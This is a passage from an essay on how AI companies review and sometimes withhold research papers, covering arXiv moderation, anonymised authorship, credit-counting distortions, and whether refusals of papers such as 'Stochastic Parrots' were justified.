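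Satisfying these rules doesn't guarantee acceptance. Neel Nanda, later a coauthor of DeepMind's autoencoder report, once tried to post an earlier piece of forum research on arXiv. Moderators rejected it twice, the second time after he had put it into the usual format for a paper. Authors who use AI to speed up the conversion have reason to check the result, since CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv may suspend people for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist.

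Conferences can be more flexible about names. FAccT printed the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and her affiliation, "The Aether". At conferences with double-blind review, reviewers do not see the authors' names or employers, so removing a company's name should make little difference to whether they accept a paper.

The affiliation listed on a paper might affect how many people notice it. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences to measure the visibility of preprints, meaning how widely they had become known outside the review process. At ICML, a machine learning conference, visibility was about 11% for preprints from the ten highest-ranked affiliations and 7% for the others. At EC, a conference on economics and computation, the figures were 22% and 18%. The differences are small and may reflect better-known authors as much as better-known institutions.

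### How distortions arise

A company's edits are the hardest distortions for readers to notice, because the published paper looks complete, as Google's paper on recommendation systems does. Removing names also distorts later counts of who does critical research. Strauss and colleagues divide credit for a paper among institutions according to how many of its listed authors each one has. By that method, Google gets no credit for "Stochastic Parrots", although five of the seven people who wrote it worked there, and the University of Washington gets half the credit instead of two sevenths.

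Authors can understate or overstate their own case. David Robinson's essay may understate his if his contract kept him from giving examples, while HonestAGI overstated its case by accusing Huawei's staff of knowing misconduct. Faulty memory and haste also cause errors, such as the wrong firing date in Satrajit Chatterjee's complaint. Emails and notes from the time are the best protection against such errors.

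Blogs and forums let authors publish before anyone has checked the work, though readers can object within hours. A post may disappear, as HonestAGI's did, or exist in several copies, so that correcting one leaves the others unchanged.

Journalists are usually more interested in a dispute than in a research finding. Readers can check the coverage against the original if the researcher has published it, as Miles Brundage had, but not if it was a private message like Cunningham's farewell.

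### Papers that never came out

All these comparisons depend on work that somebody managed to publish or leak. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers from three companies by subject, but it too could count only what those companies had released. If a subject has few papers, a company may have ignored it, studied it without success, or withheld the results.

Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the AI companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial use. If company review were the main reason for so few, a much larger share of university papers should have covered these subjects, but only 6% did. Company review therefore probably doesn't explain most of the scarcity. The comparison is imperfect, though, because academics may have avoided these subjects for lack of the companies' data.

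The total number of refusals is hard to estimate from the known ones. Among the papers in these cases, only "Stochastic Parrots" and "Stronger Baselines" met a well-documented refusal from Google. The total would be about four if half of all refused papers eventually come out, but about 200 if one in a hundred does. The cases give no evidence of which rate is closer to the truth.

The cases also can't show how good the refused papers were. Suppose a company refuses 40 sound papers and 60 weak ones, and authors fight for ten of the sound ones but only three of the weak ones. Outsiders would see 13 papers, 77% of them sound, and would think badly of the company even though most of its refusals were right. The papers that get out could also be weaker than those that stay in, because the strongest critical papers may rely on internal data that nobody can lawfully release.

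Both papers that Google refused had coauthors outside the company, and one of those coauthors, Bender, had tenure. Without coauthors like these, an equally good paper might never have been released.

### Whether some refusals were right

Companies can fairly say that some papers they refuse are weak. "Stochastic Parrots" contained a badly wrong energy figure, and Google's committee had a serious scientific objection to "Stronger Baselines". Work that avoided company review had faults too, including Balaji's percentages and El-Mhamdi's claim that large models were "bound to be dangerous".

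But most of these faults called for corrections, which outside critics were able to supply. The objection to the chip paper was more fundamental, but later tests on public designs supported the draft's broad conclusion. In both cases, the company could have published a detailed rebuttal alongside the paper and let readers judge both, but it did not.

The argument from risk is harder to assess. None of the papers that came out is known to have helped an attacker or revealed a damaging trade secret. That is weak evidence about refused papers in general, because researchers have good reason not to leak dangerous ones. DeepMind's blocked work on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems may have been dangerous, but nobody outside the company has seen it, so outsiders can't judge how much it would have helped an attacker.
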